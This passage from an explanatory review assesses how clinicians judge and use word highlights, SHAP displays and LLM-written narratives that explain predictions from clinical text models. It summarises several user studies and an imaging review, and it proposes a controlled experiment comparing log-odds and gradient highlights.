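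GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome but had no access to the transformer's calculation. It could explain why a patient with these findings might die, but it could not identify which findings the transformer had used. The favourite explanation, like the code descriptions in the 2018 study, was therefore not based on the model's internal workings. Hou and Wang also point out that the written reasons lack grounded evidence.

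The survey can't show whether participants disliked the attention highlights because the score was faulty, the highlights used a single colour, too many words were coloured, or the model really did use "of" and "with". It also showed each method on only one patient, so a participant who preferred LIME to attention may have been reacting to the clearer case. Hou and Wang checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obviously wrong or irrelevant information. The survey therefore can't show how clinicians would react to bad highlights, which a hospital system would sometimes produce.

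The model was not very good. It was right for 88% of the test patients, while always predicting survival would have been right for 90%. Some of the odd highlights may therefore have correctly shown which words drove its predictions.

Preferences also varied with the time available. Of the 12 who preferred LIME, nine expected it to save considerable or significant time, compared with ten of the 15 who preferred written reasons. One participant said, "Highlight saves time and we need that", but wanted the written reasons when there was more time.

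The four methods differed in both how they calculated the explanation and how they presented it. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, based every format on SHAP scores, so their results say more about presentation. Their system processes transcripts of interviews and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. A language model first summarises each part of the interview, and a BERT-style classifier then reads the summaries. Twenty-eight experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

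| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the top words | 2.18 |
| Words highlighted in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Highest-scoring sentence for each main symptom | 4.25 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The four formats that used sentences or narratives scored significantly higher than the two that used single words, but did not differ significantly from one another. Five raters also judged how well each format fitted clinical reasoning, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

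Clinicians can therefore dislike word highlights even when they like another display of the same scores. A developer who gets complaints about a heatmap could try showing whole sentences before replacing the attribution method. Psychosis interviews may be a special case, because clinicians assess them by symptom and learn little from a single word like "sometimes", while a cardiologist can learn much more from "furosemide".

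The classifier reads summaries written by a language model, so the word scores apply to that model's wording, not the patient's. This may have made the highlights less useful to a psychiatrist, who would care about the patient's words. The narratives therefore include a quotation from the interview.

Turning scores into sentences also adds errors. Fong and colleagues choose the sentence with the highest average SHAP score. If the average is taken over words, a four-word sentence with one word at +0.4 and the rest at zero averages 0.10, while a 20-word sentence with three such words averages 0.06, even though it moved the prediction three times as far. Another language model writes the narratives, and an automatic check found that 6.8% of their statements were contradicted. The narratives scored well for interpretability, but a clear narrative gives readers no reason to look for mistakes.

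The questionnaire may have raised the ratings. In it, the researchers told the experts that the system was over 90% accurate, called this "very exciting" and invited them to join the paper as clinical advisors. That would probably affect all seven formats, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. However, clinicians had helped to design some of the new formats, and the raters could easily guess which ones the researchers hoped would be rated highest.

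*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) combined a SHAP word map with a written report for a model that detects cognitive impairment from short speech recordings. Two primary care physicians reviewed 70 reports and found that the reports closely matched the patients' language problems. Five other clinicians gave the system 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nobody rated the word map separately, and the 70 cases included only correct predictions.

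The language model that wrote these reports received the transcript and the prediction as well as the SHAP scores, so it could have written a convincing report from the transcript alone. A simple check would be to shuffle the SHAP scores among the words and generate the reports again. If physicians rated the new reports just as highly, their ratings would not be evidence that the original scores were informative.

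### Do highlights improve decisions?

None of these text studies gave clinicians the same cases with and without highlights and compared their decisions. The closest is a second experiment by Feng and colleagues. Their model selected at most 20 sentences from each patient's notes, and a physician read them one at a time, starting with the one that had the most attention. After each sentence, the physician could predict whether the patient had died or ask for the next one.

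The physician reached a conclusion in 98.5% of 255 cases and was right in 82.7% of those, averaged over patients who died and patients who survived. For correct predictions, the physician needed about four sentences, roughly 0.5% of the notes. This suggests that a few well-chosen sentences can contain much of the information in a long record, which is the most practical argument for highlighting.

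However, the experiment had no comparison group. Another physician might have done as well with four sentences from the most recent note, or with four found by searching for words like "intubated". The experiment also left out every case the model got wrong, so the result can't show whether the selected sentences would help a doctor catch the model's errors.

The physician was right about 96.3% of the survivors but only 69.2% of the patients who died, so a doctor who relied on the selected sentences would have missed about three in ten of the deaths. The physician commented that an alarming finding can mean opposite things depending on what else is wrong with the patient. Feng and colleagues suggest highlighting the sentences within the full document, which would restore the context, but they did not test this.

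Research on medical images has gone further. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heatmaps laid over scans. The table shows the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
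|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations appear to improve decisions less when they are compared with the model's prediction alone rather than with unaided judgment. In one of the studies with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad highlights. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the highlights, 31% changed for the worse.

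Other careful studies in the review were no more favourable to heatmaps. In one, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest display of the prediction. In the review's one real-time test in an emergency department, 45 physicians saw chest X-ray predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. The 51 studies had a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

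Heatmaps also did little to protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. In a study of ten clinicians, 86% of decisions followed the model even when the researchers had chosen cases that it got wrong. In a larger experiment, covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but excludes it because people had designed the explanations by hand.

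Displays that made clinicians weigh alternatives gave more promising results. In one study, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. A text display with red and blue words also shows evidence on both sides, but a few blue words may not make a doctor consider the alternative as actively as a separate argument for it would.

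These findings may not carry over to clinical notes. A radiologist can look at the whole scan with or without a heatmap, but a doctor with ten minutes can't read a year of notes. Highlights could help more with notes because they save the doctor from searching. They could also do more harm, because the doctor may never read an unhighlighted paragraph that contradicts the prediction.

### Why the three kinds of result can differ

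Clinicians can call a phrase relevant without looking at the patient's outcome or the model. When a model wrongly predicts heart failure, the highlighted words may include "furosemide", which is just as relevant as it would be in a correct prediction. If right and wrong predictions both come with relevant words, the words can't help a doctor tell which predictions are right.

Preference depends on things such as reading time and familiar language. People also judge their own understanding poorly. One of the imaging studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of model output and found that they often overestimated how much they understood.

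To improve decisions, highlights have to make a doctor more likely to accept correct predictions, less likely to accept wrong ones, or both. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how this works. A doctor who rejects a prediction chooses the opposite answer, and the last two columns give the number of right decisions out of 100:

| Display | Accepts correct predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Model 80% accurate | Model 60% accurate |
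|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 85% | 60% | 76 | 67 |
| Persuasive highlights | 95% | 80% | 80 | 65 |
| Informative highlights | 90% | 40% | 84 | 78 |

Persuasive highlights make the doctor trust every prediction more. With the better model, this raises her correct decisions from 76 to 80, even though she catches only half as many of the model's errors. With the weaker model, it lowers them from 67 to 65. Researchers who measured only accuracy, and tested only the better model, would conclude that the highlights work. Informative highlights help with both models because they make her more sceptical when the model is wrong.

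The effect would be severe for rare diseases. At the threshold described earlier for *Deep EHR*, only 14.5% of heart-failure alarms were correct. If persuasive highlights changed acceptance by the same amounts as in the table, doctors would accept about 12 more false alarms for each additional correct one. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to an extra blood test, but it would not be if it led to months of unnecessary medication.

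Highlights can be faithful to the model without being informative to doctors. If a model misreads "no atrial fibrillation" and the display highlights the words it relied on in red, a careful doctor sees the "no" and rejects the prediction, while a hurried one sees only the red words and accepts it. A deletion test on the model therefore can't replace a test with doctors.

### A direct comparison of log-odds and gradient highlights

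None of the clinician studies described here compares log-odds highlights with gradient highlights on the same model. Gehrmann and colleagues tested gradients against concepts from a different model, and Mullenbach and colleagues compared scores from different models. The clinician studies therefore neither directly support nor contradict the 2018 judgement.

A direct test should use a network with at least one hidden layer after pooling. In a simpler network, isolated-phrase scores and gradient times input could be identical, and doctors would be comparing two copies of the same display. Six displays would be enough to separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of the sign:

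| Display | Score | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | None | None |
| Placebo | Similarity to a textbook description of heart failure | One |
| Unsigned log-odds | Size of the isolated-phrase score | One |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient | One |
| Signed log-odds | Isolated-phrase score | Two |
| Gradient times input | Dot product of gradient and embedding | Two |

The idea for the placebo comes from the code descriptions that Mullenbach and colleagues tested. The placebo looks medically sensible but contains no information about the network. To be worth installing, a display should lead to better decisions than the placebo does.

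All the highlighted displays should join words into the same phrases, colour the same share of each record and use the same shades. Otherwise, doctors might prefer one score because it colours fewer words. The researchers should also run deletion tests on the network beforehand, so they know how faithful each display is. They should not remove examples that look wrong.

The records would come from past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Each doctor could read 36 records, six with each display, and three of the model's predictions in each set of six would be wrong. No doctor would see the same record twice, and across the study each record would appear equally often with each display. This balancing would avoid the problem in Hou and Wang's survey, where the method and the patient changed together.

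For each record, the doctor would first read the notes without a prediction and decide whether the patient is likely to develop heart failure. She would then see the prediction with its display and make a final decision. The main result would be how often doctors accept wrong predictions, measured separately from how often they accept correct ones. The researchers would also record reading time and ask the doctor afterwards about an important finding that the display had left uncoloured. Doctors should give their relevance and preference ratings last, so the ratings don't influence their decisions.

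Such a study would need to be much larger than most of those described here. Suppose doctors accept 60% of wrong predictions with one display and 50% with another. The study would need about 385 decisions on wrong predictions for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Each doctor provides three, so it would need about 130 doctors, and more if it tests several pairs of displays. At three minutes per record, the task would take each doctor just under two hours. Three minutes may be too short for a year of notes, since the clinicians who labelled Gehrmann's discharge summaries took up to ten minutes on each.

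Half of the predictions would be wrong, unlike in practice, and doctors who noticed this might become unusually suspicious. But the researchers could use the two acceptance rates to estimate how many decisions would be right at the hospital's real error rate, as in the table of invented rates.

If gradient times input did as well as signed log-odds, and both did better than the two unsigned displays, the main fault of the 2018 gradient highlights would be the missing sign. If signed log-odds did clearly better than gradient times input, the calculation itself would matter, and doctors' decisions would support Liu and colleagues' preference. If doctors rated the placebo highest but accepted as many wrong predictions with it as with no highlights, hospitals should stop choosing displays by how intuitive they look.
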